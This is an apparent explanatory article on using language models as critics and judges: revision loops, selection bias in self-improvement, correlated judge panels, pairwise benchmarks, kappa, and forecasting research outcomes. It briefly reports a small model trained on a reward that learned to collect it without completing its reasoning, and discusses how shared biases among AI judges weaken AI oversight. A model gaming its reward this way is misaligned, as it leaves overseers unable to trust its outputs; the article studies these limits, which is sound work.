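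The spoilage rate that wipes out the gain falls as drafts improve. With the same critic and reviser, it is 28% when half the drafts are right but only about 1.5% when 95% are. Low uptake also reduces the gain. At the 33.6% uptake that Yang and colleagues measured in their reviewer pipeline, the 5.6 points would shrink to 2.4.

Spoilage can reach about 7% of right answers without the critic being especially careless. This happens if the critic wrongly flags 20% of right answers, the reviser acts on 80% of those flags, and 44% of the resulting changes break the answer. In 1,000 drafts, 800 of them right, the critic would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag 160. Most of its warnings would therefore be false, even though it is much more likely to flag a wrong answer than a right one.

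Further rounds don't necessarily help. If the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards the level at which repairs and spoilage balance:

repair / (repair + spoilage)

The chance of correcting a wrong draft is the chance that the critic detects the error, times the chance that the reviser acts on the criticism, times the chance that the revision fixes the error. In this example, the product is 0.28. If revision also makes 7% of correct drafts wrong, corrections and new errors cancel out at 80% accuracy, so drafts that start at 90% accuracy get worse on average. Reducing that 7% to 2% raises the break-even point to 93%. In practice, the errors left after the first round are probably harder to detect, which would make later rounds even less useful.

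One safeguard is to have a critic compare the revision with the original. If it picks the right version 80% of the time when exactly one is right, it keeps 80% of the repairs and lets through 20% of the damage. In the example where repairs and damage cancel out, this raises the gain from zero to 3.4 points. But the calculation assumes that errors in the comparison are independent of the critic's earlier errors. A critic that wrongly objected to the original may well prefer the revision for the same reason.

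KARMA and GEPA keep an edit only if a measured score rises, but chance error in the score can still lead them to reject good edits and accept bad ones. If an edit lowers the true score by five points and the chance error has a standard deviation of five points, the edit has about a one-in-six chance of appearing to help. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show that the test overrates such accepted edits by 1.53 standard deviations on average. Their measured gain would therefore average about 2.6 points, even though each lowers the true score by five.

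The bias can be large in practice. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over 20 rounds, reusing the same tasks to choose between versions. With 16 tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on fresh tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When they ran GEPA on classifying banking queries with 16 validation tasks, the reported gain was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting edits did no better than keeping the highest-scoring version. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 tasks that the loop had never used removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about six points.

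### What a lesson is worth

A lesson's value is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it, on the same kind of task. If an agent always has the lesson in its prompt and succeeds 70% of the time, the lesson could have raised its success rate by ten points or lowered it by five. More attempts with the lesson would measure the 70% more precisely, but they would not measure the success rate without it.

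Comparing attempts that happened to use a lesson with those that didn't can also mislead. An agent might retrieve a lesson only for hard tasks, where the lesson raises its success rate from 30% to 40%, and not for easy tasks, where it succeeds 80% of the time. The logged success rate is then 40% with the lesson and 80% without, so a helpful lesson looks harmful. Conversely, a useless lesson can look helpful if the agent writes it after a failure. If an agent has a 60% chance of passing a task on every attempt, it will pass 60% of its retries even if the lesson is blank.

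Switching the lesson on and off at random avoids both problems, but small effects take many attempts to detect. With success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) require about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts in each group. To tell 65% from 60%, that means about 1,470 attempts with the lesson and as many without. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number.

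Running the same tasks both ways can reduce the number needed, because tasks that the agent always passes or always fails no longer add noise. The number becomes 7.85 × v / 0.05², where v is the variance of the difference in outcome on one task. In Hu and Tang's experiments with rewritten instructions, v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2, which gives roughly 95 to 630 tasks. An agent whose results vary a lot between identical runs would need more.

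Testing many lessons brings back the selection problem. If 20 useless lessons are tested with a 5% false-alarm rate, on average one will pass, and the lesson with the best result will look better than it is. A lesson's value also depends on the rest of the playbook. If two lessons give the same advice, removing either one alone may change nothing, but removing both would hurt.

### How many human labels a critic can save

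To reduce the number of human labels they need, people who evaluate models often have a critic mark every answer and people mark a random sample. If the critic passes 80% of 10,000 answers, but its pass rate on the sample is six points higher than the human one, the corrected score is 74%. This correction removes the critic's bias on average, but it is only as precise as the human sample allows.

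Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much such methods can save. If the critic's marks have correlation ρ with the human ones, no unbiased method of this kind can stretch the human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the critic agrees with the human marks at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model succeeds. The factor is therefore at most two. An evaluation that would take 1,000 human labels without a critic still takes at least 500 with one, even if the critic marks a million answers.

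High agreement with human marks doesn't solve this problem. If a model is right 90% of the time, a critic that passes every answer agrees with the human marks 90% of the time but is useless. A critic with the same agreement that passes 95% of the right answers catches only 45% of the wrong ones, and it cuts the 1,000 labels to about 824. If it instead catches every wrong answer and makes all its mistakes on right ones, the number falls to 556.

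The proof applies to right-or-wrong marks and a uniformly random human sample, and it treats the critic as a black box. A similar limit holds for the standard correction method when the critic can give probabilities. The most important assumption is that judging is about as hard as doing the task. Where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, a critic can agree with people more often than the judged model succeeds, and the bound no longer applies. In tests on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench with right-or-wrong marks, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

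Skipping the human sample is riskier than it seems from the agreement figure. At 95% agreement, a critic can overrate one model by five points and underrate another by five, so it can't be trusted to rank models less than ten points apart. It can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a critic grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model it judges correctly answers all the questions the critic does, plus some the critic gets wrong. The critic marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so it ranks the best model last.

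If a critic's error rates are known, they can be used to correct a model's score without a new sample for every model. If a critic accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and passes 70% of a model's answers, the model's true score is (0.7 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 71%. If the critic instead accepts 30% of wrong answers, the true score is about 67%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output, which is important because a critic's error rates on last year's models may not hold for this year's.

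### Why panels of critics disappoint

If three critics are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, so adding the second and third critics doesn't improve accuracy.

Real panels are closer to the second case than their variety suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With k critics whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

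k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured φ was 0.391, which makes nine critics worth 2.18 votes and puts a limit of about 2.6 on any panel with the same correlation, however large. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of those questions were ambiguous, since the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But the panel was also worth only two votes on pairwise judgements with settled answers. Its accuracy there was 92.7%, below the best member's 95.5%, though finding the best member requires knowing the answers.

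Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of 130 models. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the paper's measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It also counts two wrong answers as agreement only when they are the same. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

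The same study found that critics give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine critics, the link between similarity and higher marks remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The choice of critics for a panel can therefore affect which model wins. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

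Averaging more critics reduces their random noise much faster than their shared bias. In an example from Arbuzov, averaging twelve critics whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 cuts the noise to 29% of a single critic's. It reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent critics would, so the panel is almost as biased as one critic.

Taking more votes from a critic can make the answers it accepts less reliable. If a wrong answer fools the critic on 60% of calls, a majority vote over many calls will accept it almost every time. More votes also help right answers that the critic accepts on more than half of calls, so reliability falls only if the number of accepted wrong answers grows by a larger factor than the number of accepted right ones. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight critics. On that benchmark, more votes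 lowered the share of accepted answers that were right, but on a set of science questions they did not.

A more refined approach is to estimate how reliable each critic is and weight its votes accordingly. The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, does this without an answer key. It estimates the answers from the votes, estimates each voter's error rates from those answers, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. Qian, Sun and colleagues do something similar for comparisons in *Who can we trust?*. They add a parameter for each critic to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate it together with the ranking, so critics whose verdicts fit a consistent order count for more. On several text-evaluation benchmarks, their method matched human judgements better than simple averaging.

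This works when some critics are noisier than others, but a shared bias can look like reliability. If two critics out of three favour long answers, they will often agree, and the method may rate the third as unreliable. In Kohli's experiment, Dawid-Skene lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Across four datasets, neither it nor weighting critics by their known accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap to an independent panel.

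Human judgements can expose a bias that all the critics share. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first estimates how much each critic favours outputs in a particular position and removes that effect. It then looks for the main patterns of agreement and difference in the critics' rankings, and uses a small number of human comparisons to find the mix of patterns that best fits people's preferences. Ranking 50 systems from human votes alone requires estimating 49 differences, but fitting a mix of three patterns requires only three numbers. This advantage disappears if people care about something that none of the patterns captures, so *DIAL* tests its predictions on held-out human comparisons and gives the critics less weight when they predict poorly.

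## Pairwise judgement tested against known answers

Researchers test pairwise judgement on pairs labelled either by people's preferences or by a correctness checker. In spring 2026, the best critics matched over 95% of correctness labels but only about 85% of preference labels, roughly GPT-4's rate in 2023.

### How the benchmarks are built

MT-Bench compares a model's judgements with human preferences. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer its 80 questions, which fall into eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with 85% of the votes, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement ranged from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Many of the comparisons were easy because the six models ranged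 from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant. A critic choosing between two drafts from the same current model usually has to compare answers that are more similar in quality.

Votes are less useful when the question is hard, because most people can't check a competition proof in a few minutes and may pick the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used correctness instead. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, and a program compared each answer with the known solution. They kept only questions that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, style provides little evidence of which is right. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

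JudgeBench also has the critic judge each pair in both orders, and gives credit only if it picks the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 51% when prompted only for a verdict, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That is a little harsh, since a critic that chose between the two answers at random each time would score only 25% under this rule.

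RewardBench, also from 2024, combines several older datasets on chat, safety and reasoning. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. In some datasets the choice records a preference, and in others it rests on correctness, as when working code is paired with buggy code. Tan and colleagues noted that the strongest model had already reached 97% on the reasoning part, probably because developers had trained models on some of the same data. RewardBench 2 uses new prompts and usually sets one good answer against three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

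### Twenty-one critics on the same pairs

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 critics from nine developers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgements. Every critic used the same comparison template. Where they could, the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning or cut it to a minimum, so some critics would probably do better in normal use.

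The table gives the share of labels that eight of the 21 matched, with each critic's rank by kappa in parentheses.

| Critic | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (1) | 96.4% (2) | 95.6% (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% (2) | 95.6% (1) | 94.3% (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% (3) | 79.1% (13) | 92.1% (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% (5) | 66.4% (20) | 89.2% (17) |
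| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% (7) | 81.2% (9) | 94.0% (5) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% (8) | 66.7% (18) | 88.3% (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% (17) | 86.8% (5) | 92.0% (10) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% (21) | 69.6% (16) | 90.1% (15) |

The 21 critics' accuracy ranged from 78.8% to 85.1% on MT-Bench and from 64.5% to 96.4% on JudgeBench. Over two years, OpenAI's models improved on JudgeBench from 66.7% (GPT-4o) to 75.1% (GPT-4.1) and then 81.2% (GPT-5.4), but their accuracy on MT-Bench barely changed, at 83.2%, 83.0% and 83.6%.

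The critics' rankings therefore varied a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 climbed 12. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its full table shows 15. Eleven of the 21 critics moved by at least four places between some pair of benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro finished in the top three on all of them.

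These shifts in rank exaggerate the disagreement between the benchmarks. Llama's fifth place on MT-Bench and MiniMax's seventeenth are only 1.3 percentage points of accuracy apart, and each figure has a sampling error of nearly one point, so rank on MT-Bench means very little. On JudgeBench, MiniMax leads Llama by 20 points, which is far too large a gap to be chance. The JudgeBench comparison is therefore much more useful for choosing a critic for mathematics or code.

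JudgeBench scores also depend on which model's answers were used to make the pairs. GPT-4o scored poorly partly because the benchmark uses questions on which it gives conflicting answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped from 64% to 45% when Tan and colleagues made another 270 pairs from its own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% on questions that were difficult for a 2024 model, and would presumably score lower on questions that are difficult for Gemini itself.

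Norman and colleagues also measured accuracy from a single judgement per pair, whereas JudgeBench requires the critic to be right in both orders. This makes a big difference for weaker critics. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that Llama 3.3 70B had an ordinary accuracy of 63% on an enlarged JudgeBench of 620 pairs, but got only 47% of pairs right in both orders.

### What kappa adds, and where the gap comes from

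Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, pₑ is 0.5, so 85% agreement gives (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70.

That is well above the 0.48 that Norman and colleagues give for MT-Bench. They call the difference between accuracy and kappa "kappa deflation", and on MT-Bench it was between 34 and 41 points for every critic. They attribute this to MT-Bench's three balanced labels (A, B and tie), which put chance agreement at about one third. But that makes the low kappa harder to explain, because lower chance agreement raises kappa for the same accuracy. With chance agreement at one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78.

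It is more likely that the two figures cover different pairs. The accuracy figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Naming a winner on one of those pairs therefore lowers a critic's kappa but doesn't affect its accuracy. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies about 65% agreement over all pairs. This is close to the 2023 data, in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% of the time with them. Agreement of 66% gives a kappa of 0.49.

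On these assumptions, the correction for chance accounts for 15 to 17 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48, depending on which adjustment comes first, and the treatment of ties accounts for the other 20 to 22. The split is approximate because the three labels are probably not equally common, but more than half of the "deflation" seems to come from changing the set of pairs.

If an application must always pick one of two candidates, the relevant figure is closer to 0.70. The lower figure matters when a false winner does harm, for example when a team replaces a working prompt with one that is no better.

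RewardBench supports this reading, because its labels contain no ties and the gap nearly disappears. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% accuracy there should give a kappa of 0.91, and the reported value is 0.90. JudgeBench's labels also contain no ties, yet Gemini's 96.4% accuracy comes with a kappa of 0.84 instead of the expected 0.93. Gemini may have declared a tie or returned no usable verdict on about 5% of JudgeBench pairs, and the accuracy figure may have excluded those pairs. Gemini would then have judged about 92% of all the pairs correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 about 94%, which would explain both Gemini's low kappa and why Opus has a higher one despite its lower accuracy.

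### Why agreement with people levels off

When people disagree about a pair, no critic can match all of them. Suppose nine people in ten prefer the first of two travel blog posts. A critic can agree with a randomly chosen person at most 90% of the time, by picking the first post. Two randomly chosen people will agree 82% of the time.

The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for MT-Bench, where people agreed with one another 81% of the time. A perfect critic could reach about 89% agreement if people split in the same proportion on every pair, but only 81% if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The best critics, at 85%, are already within that range. Even a much better model has little room to score higher, which is why GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o have similar scores.

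The critics also disagree with one another on such pairs. To find out why, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 critics compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two critics chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the individual qualities. This figure excludes two critics with severe position bias and any judgement that changed with the order of the answers. In one case, 19 critics saw the same differences between two home workout plans but weighed them differently, and split 8 to 11 over which plan was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict found the first more insightful.

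That makes it possible to adjust a critic without retraining it. Cao and colleagues kept each critic's judgements of the separate qualities and used human or benchmark labels to learn how much weight to give each one. Average agreement with labels held back for testing rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 critics improved. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, 256 labels per dataset raised agreement from 66.7% to 70.8%. But the right weights differ between datasets, and longer answers tended to win in one and lose in another. A critic adjusted to one group's taste may therefore suit another group less well.

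When critics chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Some of them were wrong about the facts, so taste doesn't explain every disagreement.

### Why correctness is easier for a critic that can solve the task

A critic that can work out that the median of [1, 3, 2, 5] is 2.5 needs little judgement to choose between the two functions, because it can pick the one that returns 2.5. If it can't do the calculation, it has to judge by which function looks more careful.

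Tan and colleagues tested the link between solving questions and judging answers by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions and comparing the results with the models' scores as critics. GPT-4o solved 55% and judged 57% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% and judged 64%, and Llama 3.1 405B solved 58% and judged 57%. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro was clearly better at judging (47%) than at solving (40%). Four models is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with the much higher scores of 2026 critics, which can solve most of these questions.

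The averages combine opposite results in mathematics and coding. In mathematics, all four models scored 5 to 27 points higher as critics than as solvers. In coding, all four scored lower as critics, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet falling from 88% as a solver to 64% as a critic. A wrong step in a proof may be easy to spot, while a bug in a long program can depend on an input the critic doesn't consider.

A critic that can solve a problem may still not use its own solution when judging other answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve some simple mathematics problems on its own but accepted a wrong answer when it saw one. On ten problems, each judged in both orders, it failed in 14 of 20 judgements. Asking it to solve the problem first, in the same reply, cut the failures to 6, though it sometimes copied the candidates' mistakes into its own working. Having it solve the problem separately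 and then putting that solution in the judging prompt cut them to 3. GPT-4 is long out of date and the test was tiny, but the remedy takes little extra work and should still help, because the critic settles on an answer before it sees the candidates'.

### Prompts, reasoning effort and longer conversations

More reasoning helps when the critic has to work out the answer. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 71% at low reasoning effort, 77% at medium and 81% at high. GPT-4o's score rose from 51% to 57% when the prompt made it write its own answer and analyse both candidates before giving a verdict.

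Reasoning effort seems to matter much less when the critic is given the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten reasoning models 600 very difficult questions, each with one attempted answer and the correct one, and asked only whether the two matched. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, and lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low did not change their accuracy.

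The prompt did change the kind of mistake the models made. With a detailed prompt, the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer was 28.9 percentage points lower. That share differed by up to 56.1 points between models, so models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in leniency.

The 96.5% figure is probably somewhat too high. For 553 of the 600 questions, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the correct label from the critics, because at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort gave the same label. An error that nearly all of them shared would therefore count as a right answer. Such errors are less likely when deciding whether two short answers match than when judging an essay, but they are still possible.

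Long conversations are harder to test because the mistake may lie in only one of many replies. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations about the same reference document and planted a single flaw in one of them. For example, the assistant might forget an instruction from the start of the conversation or invent an answer that isn't in the document. In the other conversation, the user creates a similar difficulty and the assistant handles it properly, so the critic can't identify the flawed conversation just by looking for an awkward question.

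To get credit, the critic must name the better conversation, the turn with the flaw, and which of seven types of flaw it is. In a conversation of five turns, a guess would be right once in 70 times, so this removes most of the lucky verdicts that an ordinary comparison rewards. The best and worst of the 21 critics that Tang and colleagues tested were nearly 1,200 Elo points apart. On the usual scale, if the best critic gets a pair right 97% of the time, the worst gets the same pair right about 3% of the time. Weak critics tended to name the same type of flaw repeatedly, and rewriting the prompt for a middling critic did not make it as good as the best ones.

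The benchmark favours clean cases. Another model checked that each planted flaw was present and was the only one. The researchers then removed the pairs that critics found hardest, because a human audit had found more faulty labels among them. Some of the removed pairs may have been correctly labelled but difficult. Two real conversations can also each contain several small flaws, and a critic must then weigh them to choose the better one.

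### Comparing two candidates or scoring each alone

Comparing two outputs seems easier than scoring one, since the critic doesn't need a fixed idea of what a 7 out of 10 looks like. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 30 tasks, such as summarising a contract's restrictions for a client, and told it to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. Then 51 lawyers either compared the results in pairs or scored each one against a detailed list of criteria that legal experts had written for the task.

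The comparisons favoured the intended better version 66.9% of the time and the scores 54.2%, barely above chance. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement against 4.7. All eight language models tested as critics were also more accurate when comparing than when scoring. One reason scoring was less accurate is that, for about three quarters of the criteria, the lawyers gave the same points to two versions of different quality.

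The answer key is open to question, however, because the "excellent" version was almost always the longer one. When Yang and colleagues produced new versions of the weaker work that were longer than the excellent ones, the share of pairs in which lawyers preferred the excellent version fell from 70% to 44%. The midpoint, 57%, is a rough estimate for candidates of equal length, so about two thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, because a longer legal memo can contain more analysis, but lawyers making a quick comparison may also have favoured length alone.

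In a study of peer review, however, pairwise comparison ordered papers only about as well as direct rating. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 conference submissions from their titles and abstracts, either by rating each paper from 1 to 10 or by comparing papers in pairs. They calculated Elo ratings from the comparisons. The rank correlation with the human reviewers' scores was 0.42 for direct ratings and 0.41 for Elo ratings.

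The two methods differed greatly in where their scores fell. The model put 97% of its direct ratings between 6 and 8, and the acceptance threshold was 6, so direct rating rejected only 4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below the threshold. The Elo method rejected 66% of them. To test whether direct rating judged papers poorly or just scored them too high, Huang and Zhou repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and set each method's threshold to reject 59.5%, the same share as the reviewers. Direct rating then did better than the Elo method, with a kappa of 0.11 against 0.08, and it needed 3 calls per paper instead of 12.5.

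Rejecting every paper would have been right 59.5% of the time, and no method made more accurate decisions than that. A single human reviewer's agreement with the average of the others had a kappa of 0.34. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and read only abstracts, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the scores.

The two studies can be reconciled because they used different kinds of scores. The lawyers' scores were totals from a checklist, which can miss what makes one memo better than another. GPT-4o-mini gave a single overall rating, which can capture that difference even if nearly all its ratings are too high. But an overall rating depends heavily on the scale. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had critics rate how positive or toxic a sentence was, changing only the range of numbers moved a critic's average error by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. A threshold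 set for one critic and scale should be checked again against human scores before it is used with another.

Direct ratings can also leave too many candidates tied at the top to identify the best. In the peer-review test, 87 of the 232 papers shared the top score, so the ratings could not produce a list of the best 20. Rating every candidate once and then comparing only those tied at the top would take less computation than comparing them all.

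## Predicting which research idea will turn out better

A critic comparing two finished answers can often work out which one is right, and the best critics now usually do. When the critic compares two untested ideas, it has to forecast the result of an experiment nobody has run, based on information about similar methods. For example, the success of two new methods for jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety rules) depends on how the target model reacts, and the critic can't determine that from the descriptions, however carefully it reads them.

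Even a mediocre forecast can be valuable, because testing an idea is expensive. Suppose one idea in ten works and a team tries them one at a time. In random order, it finds the good one after 5.5 attempts on average. If a critic ranks the ideas first, and places the good idea above any given dud with probability p, the average becomes

1 + 9(1 − p)

That is 4.6 attempts for p = 0.6 and about 3.1 for p = 0.77. In one set of AI research projects, discussed below, each idea took an average of 103 hours to carry out, so avoiding one attempt would save more than two working weeks.

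A fair test of forecasting has to use outcomes that the critic hasn't already read about and questions that are neither trivial nor unanswerable. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a judge sees a task, an agent's steps so far and two possible next steps. One filter shows a model only the two options, to catch trivial questions where the wording of the options gives away the answer. Another shows how both attempts continued and what grades they got, to catch questions that can't be settled even in hindsight.

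### Training a critic on past results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built their test from conference papers. Each pair consists of two methods compared in the same paper, described without their results. The winner is the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, and 16 students checked the test pairs against the original papers.

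The test has 1,585 pairs of ideas, each with at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of the critic, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises relevant older papers. This system picked the winner 77% of the time. With the same search tool but no fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better.

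Fine-tuning worked only when the training examples gave the outcome without any reasoning. GPT-4.1 scored 48% after training on its own written arguments, filtered to keep those that had reached the right verdict. Wen and colleagues suspect that a model close to guessing produces mostly unsound arguments, even when its verdict is right. The older GPT-3.5 improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% with the same training, so the examples don't seem to contain a shortcut that any model could learn.

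The paper describes the untuned models as no better than random guessing, but GPT-4.1's score of 51.9% could include some real skill. A critic got credit only if it chose the right idea in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%, as on JudgeBench, and always choosing the first idea would score zero. Guessing would score 50% only if the critic chose the same idea in both orders. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs when the order was reversed, for example, it was right on 65% of the others.

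Ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, would give half credit for each pair on which the critic changed its answer when the order was reversed. By that measure, GPT-4.1 would score between 51.9% and 76%, and the fine-tuned system between 77% and 88.5%. Fine-tuning therefore helped under either measure, but some of the 25-point gain may have come from more consistent answers rather than better forecasts.

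### Forty-five pairs against the experts

To compare the system with human experts, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 of the harder pairs. Each judgement took about nine minutes. The five experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the system.

Those percentages are 22 and 29 pairs out of 45, a difference of seven. If the system and the experts were equally good and made mistakes independently, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the system, because it had to be right in both orders while each expert answered once. The system is probably better than the experts on this kind of question, but 45 pairs are too few to show by how much.

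The experts found the task difficult and hardly had a shared view for the system to beat. On average, an expert agreed with the majority of their own group of five 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. Even the best expert on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, was right on only 27 of the 45 pairs.

The system could also have been using a shortcut. Papers usually report that their own method won, so a critic might do well by picking the newer method without judging its merits. Wen and colleagues tested for this by comparing accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won with accuracy on pairs where the older one did, and found little difference. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea also had little effect.

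They then had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. The system was right 81.3% of the time on average when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. The system therefore seems to rely on some of these features, though a complex or specialised method may sometimes win for good reasons.

The cleanest test used unpublished ideas from the projects that took 103 hours each. Half the ideas came from an AI system and half from researchers. The fine-tuned critic compared each idea with its baseline, the existing method the idea was meant to improve on, and picked the better one in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12. Always picking the baseline, or always picking the new idea, could also score well if that side won most of the comparisons.

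### The same result from a smaller model

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and kept 869 for testing. For each pair, a model predicts which idea does better on one particular benchmark, so a method can win one comparison and lose another. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, reached 77.1% accuracy after fine-tuning, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without it.

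Untuned models of the smaller size scored only 20% to 30%. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so answers that changed with the order of the options probably counted as wrong here too. If so, GPT-5's 61.1% is also further above chance than it looks.

Unlike Wen and colleagues, Mule and colleagues managed to train a critic that explains its forecast first, although it scored lower, at 71.35%. Rewarding the small model for correct predictions didn't work by itself, because the model learned to earn the reward without completing its reasoning. The researchers therefore began with examples from GPT-5, which wrote arguments for 2,125 training pairs, and kept the 1,369 arguments that ended in the right prediction. Researchers can check an explanation, though some of those 1,369 arguments probably reached the right answer by luck.

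The main test is also less of a forecast than it sounds, because the training and test sets cover the same years, though they share no ideas. The critic could therefore learn from 2023 papers what kind of method beat the methods of 2022. Leaderboard scores also tend to rise over time, so recognising the newer technique can be enough to pick the winner. However, Mule and colleagues report that their models held up in tests for a recency bias, and that the skill carried over to newer papers in other fields, such as speech synthesis, and to the pairs Wen and colleagues built.

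### Predicting which proposal experts prefer

Some research ideas can't be compared by a score. For example, a project on how future AI systems might deceive their supervisors may be useful without improving any benchmark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of AI safety researchers instead of a score and tested whether models could predict them.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Four of the ten recruited researchers scored the three proposals for each question from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher scored them at least two points apart and had strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference became the pair's label. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. These two rules left 92 pairs from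 50 proposals.

To estimate how well people would do, they compared the labels with the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The labels and scores agreed on 77% of the 85 pairs where they could be compared. Agreement was 83% on pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of those.

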